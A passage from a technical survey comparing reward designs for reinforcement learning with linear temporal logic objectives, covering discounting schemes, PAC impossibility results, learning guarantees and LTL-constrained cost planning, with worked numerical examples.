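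For FG y, "eventually stay in yellow forever", one pair is enough: the agent must leave yellow only finitely often and be in yellow infinitely often. Suppose it gets 1 for each step in yellow and −P for each step outside. It starts on an exposed yellow patch, where wind blows it out of yellow on 10% of steps. It can stay there, or it can spend 20 steps outside yellow to reach a sheltered patch that it never has to leave. Only the move to the sheltered patch satisfies the formula. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the values are

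- 0.9 − 0.1P for staying on the exposed patch;
- γ²⁰ − (1 − γ²⁰)P for moving to the sheltered one.

The second value minus the first is (γ²⁰ − 0.9)(1 + P). Moving therefore has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.995. The size of the penalty P makes no difference, because increasing it raises the penalty for the wind's interruptions and for the journey to shelter in the same proportion.

Hahn and colleagues showed in 2019 that the scheme can also fail for structural reasons. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, this failure arises when the environment has rejecting end components or the automaton has several pairs. The policy with the highest reward may then satisfy the formula with probability less than 1, even if another policy satisfies it with probability 1.

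Automata with several pairs are harder to turn into rewards. For the formula "stay in yellow forever or stay in red forever", being in red counts towards one pair and against the other, so a single number per state cannot serve both. Training for one pair at a time doesn't solve this either. If the agent is equally likely to land on a yellow island or a red one, training it only on the yellow pair gives it no reason to stay on the red island. It may then satisfy the formula only half the time, while an agent that stays on whichever island it reaches always satisfies it.

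### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues proposed a different reward, based on an LDBA. They add a goal state to the product MDP. Each time the agent visits an accepting state, the run ends at the goal with a small probability p and otherwise continues. The agent receives a reward only for reaching the goal, and this reward is not discounted.

If the goal is worth 1, a run that would make n accepting visits has an expected reward of

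1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The total reward is 1 for a run with infinitely many accepting visits and shrinks towards 0 with p for a run with only finitely many. The expected total reward therefore approaches the satisfaction probability as p shrinks. Delays and return times no longer matter, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 1 for every value of p. The safe policy from the previous example scores 1 and the risky one scores α.

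However, the lack of discounting creates a problem for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each state and updates each estimate from those at the next state. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that if all estimates start at 1, Q-learning can never lower any of them. In a trap, for example, the estimates stay at 1 because the estimates at the next state are also 1, even though the true value is 0.

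The scheme can also be slow. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) compared several methods in a simulated office with icy patches, where the agent had to patrol between locations. Hahn and colleagues' 2019 method needed the most training steps to converge.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues give the reward directly at the accepting states and use two discount factors:

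| | Reward | Discount applied to everything later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting state | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other state | 0 | γ |

An agent that is in an accepting state at every step receives a total return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, which is the maximum for any run, so the proxy value is on the same scale as a probability.

Both factors have to approach 1, but γ must do so much faster, so that the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. To see why, take a loop in which 10 ordinary states separate each accepting visit from the next. Its value, starting from the accepting state, is

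(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ¹⁰).

An agent in this loop satisfies the formula with certainty, so the value should be close to 1. With both discount factors at 0.99, it is only 0.096. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values that Bozkurt and colleagues use in their experiments, it is 0.990. A gap of 100 ordinary states would reduce it to about 0.91, so environments with longer gaps need a γ even closer to 1. With the same two discount factors, policy A scores 0.6 and policy B scores 0.9998.

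Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy converges to its satisfaction probability by bounding it from both sides:

1. A run that satisfies the formula loses some value to discounting before it reaches its final accepting component, and some more between accepting visits. Both losses vanish as the factors approach 1 at the required rates.
2. A run that violates the formula and makes b accepting visits can receive at most 1 − γ_Bᵇ, which goes to 0 as γ_B approaches 1.

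In a finite environment there are finitely many deterministic policies over the product states, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between their satisfaction probabilities. Once every proxy value is within half that difference of the true probability, the policy with the highest proxy value must also be probability-optimal. A good enough γ therefore exists, but its size depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. (Impossibility results show that this difficulty isn't specific to the two-discount scheme.)

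One of their experiments resembles the choice between A and B. A robot on a 20-cell grid moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. It must reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. From one corner, the shortest route has a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 training episodes, the learned policy took a different route, which reaches safety with probability 1.

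### Rewarding the accepting sets not yet visited

The LDBA-based rewards described so far assume a single set of accepting states. For the FlatWorld formula, this means the automaton must track the colours in a fixed order, so the agent gets its first reward only after visiting all three in that order. Hasanbeig and colleagues instead use a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets. A run must visit each set infinitely often to be accepted. The FlatWorld automaton would have three accepting sets, one for each colour.

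The program keeps a list of accepting sets that the agent still has to visit. Entering a set on the list gives a positive reward and removes that set. When the agent visits the last set on the list, the list is refilled with all the others. An agent that sits in red receives one reward and then nothing more until it has visited other colours. An agent that circles receives three rewards per lap in either direction, instead of one at most. More frequent rewards also help with sparse feedback, a separate problem in training. (Read literally, the definition has a gap. If there is only one accepting set, the refilled list is empty and the rewards stop after the first visit, so a program must handle that case separately.)

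Even if no policy can satisfy the formula, some policies still get more of this reward than others. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the agent will then learn to visit as many different accepting sets as it can. If a wall surrounded yellow, for example, the FlatWorld agent would still learn to visit red and green.

There are two objections to the scheme. The first, which Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) make in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, is that the policy has no record of which sets the agent has already visited. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that the current automaton state always determines which sets these are, but this is not true of the compact automaton that Oura and colleagues use for "visit a and b forever and never enter c", which has only one state apart from failure. The agent needs b after visiting a, and a after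 visiting b, but the automaton state is the same in both cases, so the policy has no basis for choosing which to visit next.

Oura and colleagues solve this by adding one bit per accepting set to the automaton state. A bit becomes 1 when the agent visits its set, and all bits return to 0 when every set has been visited. They prove that the larger automaton accepts exactly the same runs. With three accepting sets, the number of automaton states can grow sevenfold, because the bits have seven possible combinations once all ones is excluded.

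The other objection is that Hasanbeig and colleagues' optimality proof treats the expected reward as the satisfaction probability multiplied by a factor that is the same for all policies. This is false under ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.95, policy A's value of 12 is 0.6 × 20, while policy B's value of 7.2 is 1 × 7.2. B's factor is smaller because B arrives later. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, also call the single-discount version technically flawed and cite a 2020 paper by Hahn and colleagues for the demonstration. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention the alternative of discounting only at states where the agent receives a positive reward, but they treat it as a matter of tuning.

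### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues build their method around that kind of discounting. The agent receives 1 for each accepting visit, and a visit's weight depends only on the number of accepting visits before it. The first counts 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, however many steps separate them.

With γ = 0.95, an accepting loop is now worth 20 no matter when the agent enters it. A scores 0.6 × 20 = 12 and B scores 20, so B ranks higher. (If the first visit is discounted too, the scores are 11.4 and 19, in the same ratio.) The safe policy that accepts every second step also scores 20, against 12 for the risky one with α = 0.6. In FlatWorld, both directions around the circuit have the same value.

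The three rewards that avoid ordinary discounting are closely related. Multiplying the eventually discounted value by 1 − γ gives Hahn and colleagues' expected reward with p = 1 − γ. The two-discount scheme gives the same value in the limit where ordinary states are not discounted.

Because the proxy value ignores time, it also does not distinguish an agent that completes a lap every 30 steps from one that takes a million. In practice, training runs are finite and only the visits within them count, so faster laps still earn more reward.

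### How close the proxy is to the satisfaction probability

Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every γ between 0 and 1, so the designer does not have to rely on what happens in the limit. The derivation is short. If a run makes n accepting visits, its discounted reward is

1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many visits and so receives exactly 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying everything by 1 − γ, the proxy value of a policy π splits into two parts:

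(1 − γ)V(π) = P[π ⊨ φ] + (contribution of failing runs).

A failing run with n accepting visits contributes 1 − γⁿ, weighted by its probability. This contribution is never negative, and since 1 − γⁿ is at most n · ln(1/γ), it cannot be very large if n is small. Let m(π) be the average number of accepting visits in the runs of π that fail. Then

P[π ⊨ φ] ≤ (1 − γ)V(π) ≤ P[π ⊨ φ] + m(π) · ln(1/γ).

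The rescaled proxy value can overestimate the satisfaction probability but never underestimate it. It is exact for A (0.05 × 12 = 0.6) and B (0.05 × 20 = 1), because A's failing runs never reach an accepting state and B has no failing runs.

The bound also limits how much satisfaction probability the agent can lose by optimising the proxy. Let π* be a probability-optimal policy and ρ the policy with the highest proxy value. Then

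P[π* ⊨ φ] ≤ (1 − γ)V(π*) ≤ (1 − γ)V(ρ) ≤ P[ρ ⊨ φ] + m(ρ) · ln(1/γ).

The satisfaction probability of ρ is therefore at most m(ρ) · ln(1/γ) below the best achievable. Voloshin and colleagues bound this gap by 2 ln(1/γ) times the largest value of m over all policies. The factor of two is unnecessary because the proxy's error is always in the same direction.

The bound is useful only if failing runs make few accepting visits. Suppose policy C completes 50 rounds in FlatWorld and then always drives into blue, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The table compares its rescaled proxy value with policy A's.

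| γ | Policy C (true probability 0) | Policy A (true probability 0.6) | Largest possible error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

At γ = 0.95, the agent would prefer C, and the bound is uninformative because it allows an error of up to 2.56, while two probabilities can differ by at most 1. If the designer knew that failing runs average at most 50 accepting visits, a γ of 0.9998 would keep the loss below about 0.01.

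If every failing run made its last accepting visit by some fixed time, the average number of accepting visits in failing runs would be bounded, since a run can make at most one visit per step. The theorem requires only that this average stay below a single limit for all policies, however long the failing runs go on.

Every failing run makes only finitely many accepting visits, but there may be no upper limit that holds for all failing runs. Suppose an agent enters blue with probability q on each lap. If q is above 0, the agent will eventually enter blue, so its satisfaction probability is 0. On average it completes about 1/q laps first, and a policy that chooses its actions at random can make q arbitrarily small. With q = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the rescaled proxy value is 0.91, higher than A's 0.6. Voloshin and colleagues accept this weakness because, they argue, nobody could tell such a policy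 from a good one in any realistic amount of time.

A common limit always exists when there are finitely many policies, as in finite environments, where deterministic policies are sufficient. Voloshin and colleagues extend the argument to everything that runs on a computer, because finite precision leaves only finitely many policies. That is true, but the limit could be so large that the bound is useless for any practical γ.

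### Choosing the reward size

Shao and Kwiatkowska try to turn such conditions into explicit settings. They use the two-discount scheme with a reward of at most U for each accepting visit, and propose

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D).

C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets trapped. N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in an accepting component. D is the expected number of non-accepting states the agent visits before it reaches such a component.

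Shao and Kwiatkowska tested the settings in a grid where an easy route passes through a row of accepting states and ends in a trap, while the correct route leads through a gate that lets the agent pass only some of the time. C and D are at most 10 here and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. They used a more cautious γ of 0.99 in most experiments. Raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 kept the agent from learning the best policy, while U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm. Training with Hasanbeig and colleagues' reward failed to converge in this grid. These results are more reliable than most in this literature because Shao and Kwiatkowska calculated the exact satisfaction probability of each learned policy with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.

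However, U = 1/C is not small enough in general. With U = 0.1, a run that makes ten accepting visits and then gets trapped scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, which is higher than the score of a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.6. With U = 0.01, the trapped run scores only 0.10. Shao and Kwiatkowska also use a counter to increase the reward gradually over the first K accepting visits. With K = 10 and U = 0.1, this reduces the trapped run's score to 0.37. A designer who is unsure about C should therefore choose a U much smaller than 1/C.

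### What happens when ordinary states are not discounted

Eventual discounting brings back the difficulty with Q-learning. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Xuan and colleagues show that this equation can have many solutions if ordinary states are not discounted.

In their example, the agent chooses between an accepting state and a rejecting state, and stays in the chosen state forever. With the reward 1 − γ_B, the accepting state's value must satisfy V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so V = 1. For the rejecting state, the equation is V = V, which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, but 2 also satisfies the equation, and an algorithm that converges to 2 will make the agent choose the rejecting state.

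Xuan and colleagues prove that the correct solution is the only one if γ is below 1, or if the values of all states in rejecting loops are fixed at 0. The designer can fix the value of the automaton's failure state at 0 because that state is known in advance. An agent that has fallen into a pit can never return to green either, but the automaton state would still be "waiting for green", so only exploration can reveal that the pit is a rejecting loop.

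A table of values that starts at 0 stays at 0 inside such a loop, so the problem may never appear in small environments. But training a neural network on other states can change its estimates for the loop, and without discounting nothing brings them back to 0. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping γ slightly below 1. The designer must then set γ close enough to 1 for the delays in the environment, which eventual discounting was meant to make unnecessary.

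The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Reward rule | Discount rule | Assumption | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting-state reward | 1 in each accepting state | γ at every step | γ suits the delays and return times | Can prefer a fast, risky policy to a slow, certain one |
| Rabin pairs (Sadigh and colleagues) | Negative in the first set of a pair, positive in the second | γ at every step | One pair and no rejecting end components | Can miss a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 |
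| Reaching a goal state (Hahn and colleagues) | Positive at the goal, which each accepting visit reaches with probability p | None | p is small enough | Q-learning can get stuck on wrong values |
| Two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | 1 − γ_B in each accepting state | γ_B in accepting states, γ elsewhere | Finite environment; γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B | The required γ depends on the unknown environment |
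| Accepting sets not yet visited (Hasanbeig and colleagues) | Positive on entering a set still on the list | γ at every step, or only where there is a reward | The automaton state determines the list | The policy may not know which set comes next; ordinary discounting still favours speed |
| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | 1 in each accepting state | γ per accepting visit, none elsewhere | Failing runs have a bounded average number of accepting visits | Policies that fail very late score well; values in traps are not unique |

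## What learning from these rewards can and cannot guarantee

Every reward in the previous section has a setting, such as a discount factor, whose safe value depends on the environment's transition probabilities. The agent doesn't know those probabilities and has to learn from samples, and no finite sample can rule out a rare event that hasn't happened yet. A sufficiently rare event barely changes the expected sum of an ordinary discounted reward, but it can change the probability of satisfying an LTL formula from 1 to 0. So a reward built from a formula remains a proxy as long as the environment is unknown.

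### Why no finite sample is enough

Suppose a robot stands on a slope with its brake on, and the formula is G s, "always stay here". In one environment the brake never slips. In another it slips with probability 0.000001 at each step, and the robot rolls away for good. The formula holds with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, because a slip that has the same small chance of happening at every step will eventually happen. Yet about 99% of 10,000-step samples from the second environment contain no slip, which makes them identical to samples from the first.

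The usual standard for a guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. A learning algorithm is PAC if, after a bounded number of samples, it has probability at least 1 − δ of producing a policy whose satisfaction probability is within η of the best achievable. The bound may depend on η, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for LTL they exist only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "be in red now and at the next step".

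The proof relies on a choice between two actions. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version, which amounts to a robot with two brakes. In environment 1, the left brake always holds and the right one slips with probability p at each step. In environment 2, the brakes are swapped. The robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it always uses the brake that holds, and with probability 0 if it always uses the other one or alternates between them forever.

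Until the agent sees a slip, its data are the same in both environments. In at least one of them, it therefore has at most an even chance of choosing a near-optimal policy. The probability of seeing no slip in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of failure is at least half of that. Keeping it down to δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

the bound that Yang and colleagues derive for a similar pair of environments. With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 1,600 samples if p is 0.001, 1.6 million if p is 0.000001, and 1.6 billion if p is a thousand times smaller still. No single N is enough for every p.

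Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. For each one, they find a repeating run in which a later change can always reverse whether the formula is satisfied. In FlatWorld, lapping red, green and yellow forever satisfies the formula, but entering blue after any number of laps violates it. They then build two environments in which the agent keeps making laps until one action leads to laps forever or the other leads into blue. The effects of the two actions are swapped between the environments.

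At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" formulas. They trace this to a lack of robustness, since an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can turn an optimal policy into one that never satisfies the formula.

Yang and colleagues also measured the effect on existing algorithms. They ran Bozkurt and colleagues' two-discount method in a two-action environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. As p fell, the method needed more samples for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy, and other algorithms behaved similarly. They call the increase exponential, but they lowered p by a constant factor each time, so an increase proportional to 1/p, as in the bound, would also look exponential.

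### Why no discount factor works everywhere

A cleverer choice of rewards doesn't avoid the problem. Alur, Bansal and colleagues show that for the formula F g, "eventually reach the goal", every discounted reward fails for some transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history. In their example, the agent chooses between a direct route and what amounts to a waiting room. The argument has three steps:

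1. Suppose the direct route always reaches the goal and the waiting room has no exit. A usable reward must then score the direct route higher by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, events after some step t can change the score by only a fraction of that margin.
3. Now suppose the waiting room does lead to the goal, but almost never within t steps, and the direct route occasionally fails. Waiting is now the only optimal choice, since it reaches the goal with probability 1. But its first t steps almost always look the same as before, so the direct route still scores higher.

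In the previous section's simple example, the slow, certain policy B overtook the fast, risky policy A only with γ above 0.975 if B needed 20 steps, and above 0.997 if it needed 200. Since the delay can be arbitrarily long, no γ fixed in advance works for every environment.

Eventual discounting avoids this problem because it ignores delays. But its error bound depends on how many times failing runs visit accepting states, and that number grows without limit as the risk per lap shrinks.

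These rewards come with PAC guarantees for the proxy but not for the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if runs that agree for long enough always receive nearly the same score. Bozkurt and colleagues' reward meets this condition for any fixed pair of discount factors. The formula G s does not, because two runs can agree for a million steps before the brake slips in one of them. An agent can therefore come provably close to the best proxy value while its distance from the best satisfaction probability remains unknown.

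### Finite-time guarantees from extra knowledge

One way to restore a PAC guarantee is to give the algorithm a lower bound p_min on all nonzero transition probabilities. If a faulty brake slips with probability at least p_min on each use, the chance that it never slips in n uses is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This bound falls below 1% after about 4,600 uses when p_min = 0.001, and after about 4.6 million when p_min = 0.000001. If the designer sets p_min higher than the true minimum, the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer may not be able to detect the error from the data.

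*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) credits Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and Ashok and colleagues (2019) with methods of this kind for reachability. Brázdil and colleagues also describe how to extend their method to LTL, and a similar extension of Ashok and colleagues' method should be possible in principle. Perez and colleagues also cite a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu that requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. In the brake example, that information is enough from the start, because it includes which brake can slip.

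Perez and colleagues use a different parameter, the recurrence time T. Every run in a finite environment eventually settles, with probability 1, into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − η. T must be large enough for this to hold under every policy that always takes the same action in the same product state. For a brake that slips with probability 0.000001, T is about 3 million steps at η = 0.05.

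Their algorithm takes T as an input and works as follows:

1. It keeps a model of the environment. Any action that the agent has tried fewer than k times in a given state counts as certain to satisfy the formula, which encourages the agent to try it.
2. It computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps from the start and updates the model.
3. It stops when the policy can no longer reach a state with insufficiently tried actions within T steps.

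For a large enough k, the final policy is within 6η of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples grows polynomially with T, 1/η and the numbers of states and actions, but it can still be very large. One test used a small grid with 12 product states, four actions and T = 19. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best satisfaction probability. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues found an optimal policy in every run they observed. They suggest that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

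A designer who knows p_min but not T can use their upper bound,

T ≤ 2|S| · log(η/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. This bound is extremely loose. For the same grid, where p_min is 0.2, it gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

### Guarantees for a different objective

The agent does not need to know the transition probabilities if the designer accepts an objective that depends mainly on the early part of a run. A fixed time limit produces such an objective, but it can remove important distinctions between formulas. As Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out, GF y and FG y both mean, for runs that end, that the agent is in yellow at the last step.

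Their own proposal is to use discounted LTL, which keeps the syntax but gives each temporal operator a discount factor. Each run then receives a score between 0 and 1:

- "Eventually green" scores γⁿ if the agent first reaches green at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- "Never blue" scores 1 − γᵐ if the agent first enters blue at step m, and 1 if it never does.
- "And" takes the lower of the two scores.

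With γ = 0.99, a brake that slips with probability 0.000001 scores about 0.9999 on average. Both brakes are now near-optimal, so the agent doesn't have to tell them apart. If two runs agree for about the first 300 steps, their scores differ by at most 0.05, so a PAC algorithm doesn't need to plan further ahead than that.

Discounting LTL changes what a formula means. Suppose the FlatWorld agent must reach green and never enter blue, and it can take either a safe route of 200 steps or a shortcut across a thin strip of blue. Under ordinary LTL, the safe route satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the shortcut with probability 0. Under discounted LTL with γ = 0.99, the safe route scores 0.13, while an agent that waits for about 69 steps, crosses the blue strip and immediately reaches green scores about 0.5. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the safe route's score to 0.82 and makes it the better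 choice, but a safe route of 1,000 steps would again score lower than waiting and crossing the strip.

If all operators have the same discount factor, Alur and colleagues can construct a reward machine whose discounted reward equals the discounted LTL score. With different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, but finite memory is enough to get as close to optimal as desired.

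### Guarantees in the limit

Another option is to keep the original formula and give up the bound on the number of samples. The limit-average reward is the mean reward per step over an infinite run, so no finite delay affects it. If the formula is "eventually reach the goal" and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step after reaching it, the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

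In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) extend this to all omega-regular objectives. Their translation preserves optimality, so any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective, whatever the transition probabilities.

Such a reward needs memory, which Le and colleagues illustrate with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits the station and then waits elsewhere forever gets the same average reward as a car that waits elsewhere from the start. They therefore use a reward machine that tracks the automaton state.

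Le and colleagues base the machine's rewards on small accepting end components that permit only one action per state. An agent that keeps to those actions visits every state in the component again and again, including an accepting one. Only runs that eventually commit to such a component receive an average reward of 1. If the machine gave 1 for every step in an accepting end component that permits more actions, an agent could stay there and still avoid the accepting states. The researchers first explain their construction assuming the possible transitions are known, then remove that assumption.

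Alur, Bansal and colleagues had shown earlier that no reward machine reading only labels can do this for "visit b infinitely often", because a run can visit b infinitely often but so rarely that its average reward is low. Le and colleagues' machine also reads the environment's states and actions, so each environment needs its own machine.

Average reward is not PAC-learnable either, so the translation cannot provide a finite-time guarantee. Le and colleagues instead prove convergence for an algorithm that approximately solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. The satisfaction probability of its policies approaches the best achievable, but the designer cannot tell how close it is at any given time.

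Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, obtain a stronger result for formulas of the form "eventually reach the goal". Their algorithm works in stages and guesses p_min instead of requiring the designer to know it. At stage k, the guess, the tolerance and the allowed failure probability are all 1/2ᵏ. The proof has three parts:

1. Eventually the guess falls below the true p_min. From then on, with enough simulations, each stage has a PAC guarantee.
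2. As in Bozkurt and colleagues' proof, there is a smallest gap in satisfaction probability between the best deterministic policies and the rest. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be exactly optimal.
3. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number. By a standard result in probability theory, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages then fail.

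With probability 1, there is therefore a stage from which every policy the agent learns is optimal. That stage may come very late, and the agent doesn't know when it has reached it. For a brake that slips with probability 0.000001, the guess is low enough from stage 20. The gap can be far smaller. In an environment with 10 states and four actions where all probabilities are multiples of 0.1, the paper's worst-case bound is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, which corresponds to stage 366.

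In practice the algorithm did much better. Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version with practical adjustments on nine benchmarks, and the satisfaction probability of the learned policy typically settled by stage 2. In a model of dining philosophers, a standard test case, the upper and lower bounds that would confirm the policy's quality only began to converge around stage 16. (One of the nine benchmarks, Zeroconf, is not much of a test, since the best achievable probability there is 0 and every policy is optimal.)

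Palasamudram and colleagues argue that the result extends to all LTL formulas, though their experiments cover only reachability. They reason that satisfying any formula reduces to reaching certain product states, and that identifying those states requires knowing only which transitions are possible.

A third kind of guarantee concerns regret, an agent's total shortfall during training compared with an agent that always follows an optimal policy. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm with a "regret-free" guarantee for LTL, which generally means that the average shortfall goes to zero. An agent could meet this standard and still use a bad policy forever, as long as it did so only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore consider the guarantee significantly weaker than their own. For a robot that has to work during training, however, the total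 shortfall may matter more than whether the policy eventually becomes optimal.

| Approach | Guarantee | When it holds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known p_min | PAC for the formula | Finite time | The designer needs a correct lower bound |
| Recurrence time (Perez and colleagues) | PAC for the formula | Finite time | The designer needs to know T or an upper bound on it |
| Discounted LTL (Alur and colleagues) | PAC for the discounted score | Finite time | Early events count more than late ones |
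| Average reward (Le and colleagues) | Satisfaction probability approaches the best achievable | In the limit | Each environment needs its own reward machine |
| Staged guesses (Palasamudram and colleagues) | Every policy is optimal from some stage onwards | In the limit | The agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage |
| Regret (Majumdar and colleagues) | Average shortfall goes to zero | In the limit | Bad policies can recur forever |

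### Continuous states and neural networks

All the guarantees in the table are for environments with finitely many states, and none covers neural networks. The PAC bounds grow with the number of states, so they give no finite figure for a continuous plane like FlatWorld. The limit results assume finitely many states or policies. Training a neural network also may not find the best policy the network could represent. A designer could divide FlatWorld into a grid, but the guarantee would then apply to the grid and only approximately to the plane.

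The impossibility results concern the worst case. Alur and colleagues note that existing methods work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. FlatWorld has such structure because its moves are deterministic. On a grid version with deterministic moves, trying an action once in a given cell would show what it does there, and p_min would be 1.

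## Ways to combine the formula with a task reward

The guarantees in the previous section cover only the formula. Choosing among policies that satisfy it equally well requires an objective that includes the task reward. Researchers have proposed several such objectives, which differ in how strictly they rank the formula above the task reward and in whether they discount the task reward or average it over time. The choice between discounting and averaging can determine whether a best policy exists.

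### Lowest cost among the probability-optimal policies

Voloshin and colleagues look for the probability-optimal policy with the lowest cost, which they define as

J + w · g.

Here g is the average cost per step in the long run, and J is the total cost of the steps before the agent settles into the states it will keep revisiting. Both count only runs that satisfy the formula. The factor w sets how much the long run matters compared with the journey there. (The paper writes λ for this factor, but here λ stands for the weight on the LTL proxy reward.)

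Suppose a robot can patrol either of two circuits. Reaching the near one costs 10, and patrolling it costs 2 per step. Reaching the far one costs 40, and patrolling it costs 1 per step. If the per-step cost has weight w, the totals are 10 + 2w and 40 + w, so the far circuit is better when w is above 30. Voloshin and colleagues prove that for a large enough w, the best policy also has the lowest average cost, but they note that a designer may be unable to check whether w is large enough.

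Their method, LTL Constrained Planning (LCP), works on the product MDP and needs a simulator that can try any action from any state. It has three steps:

1. Find the accepting end components. The program tries every action in every product state often enough to see all its possible outcomes. The number of tries is roughly proportional to 1/p_min, where p_min is a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. A graph algorithm then finds the end components that no larger one contains, and the program keeps those with an accepting state.
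2. Find the cheapest recurring behaviour in each component. The program estimates the transition probabilities and computes the policy with the lowest average cost. That policy may avoid the accepting state, as in the earlier example with costs of 4 and 7, so the program makes the agent take a random permitted action with a tiny probability.
3. Find the cheapest way in. This is a shortest-path problem with chance events. Arriving at a component incurs a final charge of w times its average cost from step 2, so a distant component can be the better target if its running cost is low.

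The finished policy follows the route from step 3 until it enters one of the target components, and then switches to the recurring behaviour from step 2.

A run that gets trapped on the way never arrives, so its cost would grow without limit. The program caps this cost at B/η, where B is larger than any cost the agent could save and η is the acceptable loss in satisfaction probability. With B = 100 and η = 0.01, the cap is 10,000. Getting trapped in an extra 2% of runs then raises a policy's average cost by about 200, which is more than it could save elsewhere. But getting trapped in an extra 0.5% of runs raises it by only about 50, so a policy that saves 60 elsewhere could still have the lower average cost. The formula therefore has absolute priority only for differences larger than η.

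Voloshin and colleagues point out that the basic version of step 3 wrongly treats every accepting component as a final destination. If the near circuit lies on the only road to the far one, the robot stops at the near circuit even when w is 100 and the far one would have a lower total cost. Their corrected version repeats step 3 for every possible set of target components and keeps the result with the lowest total cost. Ten components require 1,023 repetitions, though the number of samples needed does not grow in the same way.

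With high probability, the resulting policy is within η of the best satisfaction probability and within a second chosen tolerance of the lowest cost. This is a finite-time guarantee for both objectives at once, but the largest term in its sample bound can grow with the fourth power of 1/η, so halving η can multiply that term by 16.

The theory also assumes that every cost is above zero, because an agent could otherwise loop forever at zero cost without reaching a component. To fit FlatWorld into this scheme, a designer could set the cost to 1.1 for an ordinary step and 0.1 for a step into purple. Adding a constant to the cost of every step does not affect the ranking by average cost, but it raises the cost of each step on the way to a component, so it can change which component is the best target.

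### What the planning experiments tested

Voloshin and colleagues compared LCP with a Q-learning method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, in its standard form and with hand-tuned costs that guide the agent. In a Pacman game on a 5 × 8 grid, the agent had to collect food and avoid a ghost that chased it 40% of the time and otherwise moved at random. LCP's probability of satisfying the formula approached 1 much faster than either baseline's. In theory, LCP needed about 350 samples per state and action just to find the accepting components, but it found a good policy after 11.

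The other main test was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb to a flag. With positions and speeds divided into 1,024 states, LCP again learned to satisfy the formula. The baseline with hand-tuned costs did fairly well, and the standard baseline failed to learn.

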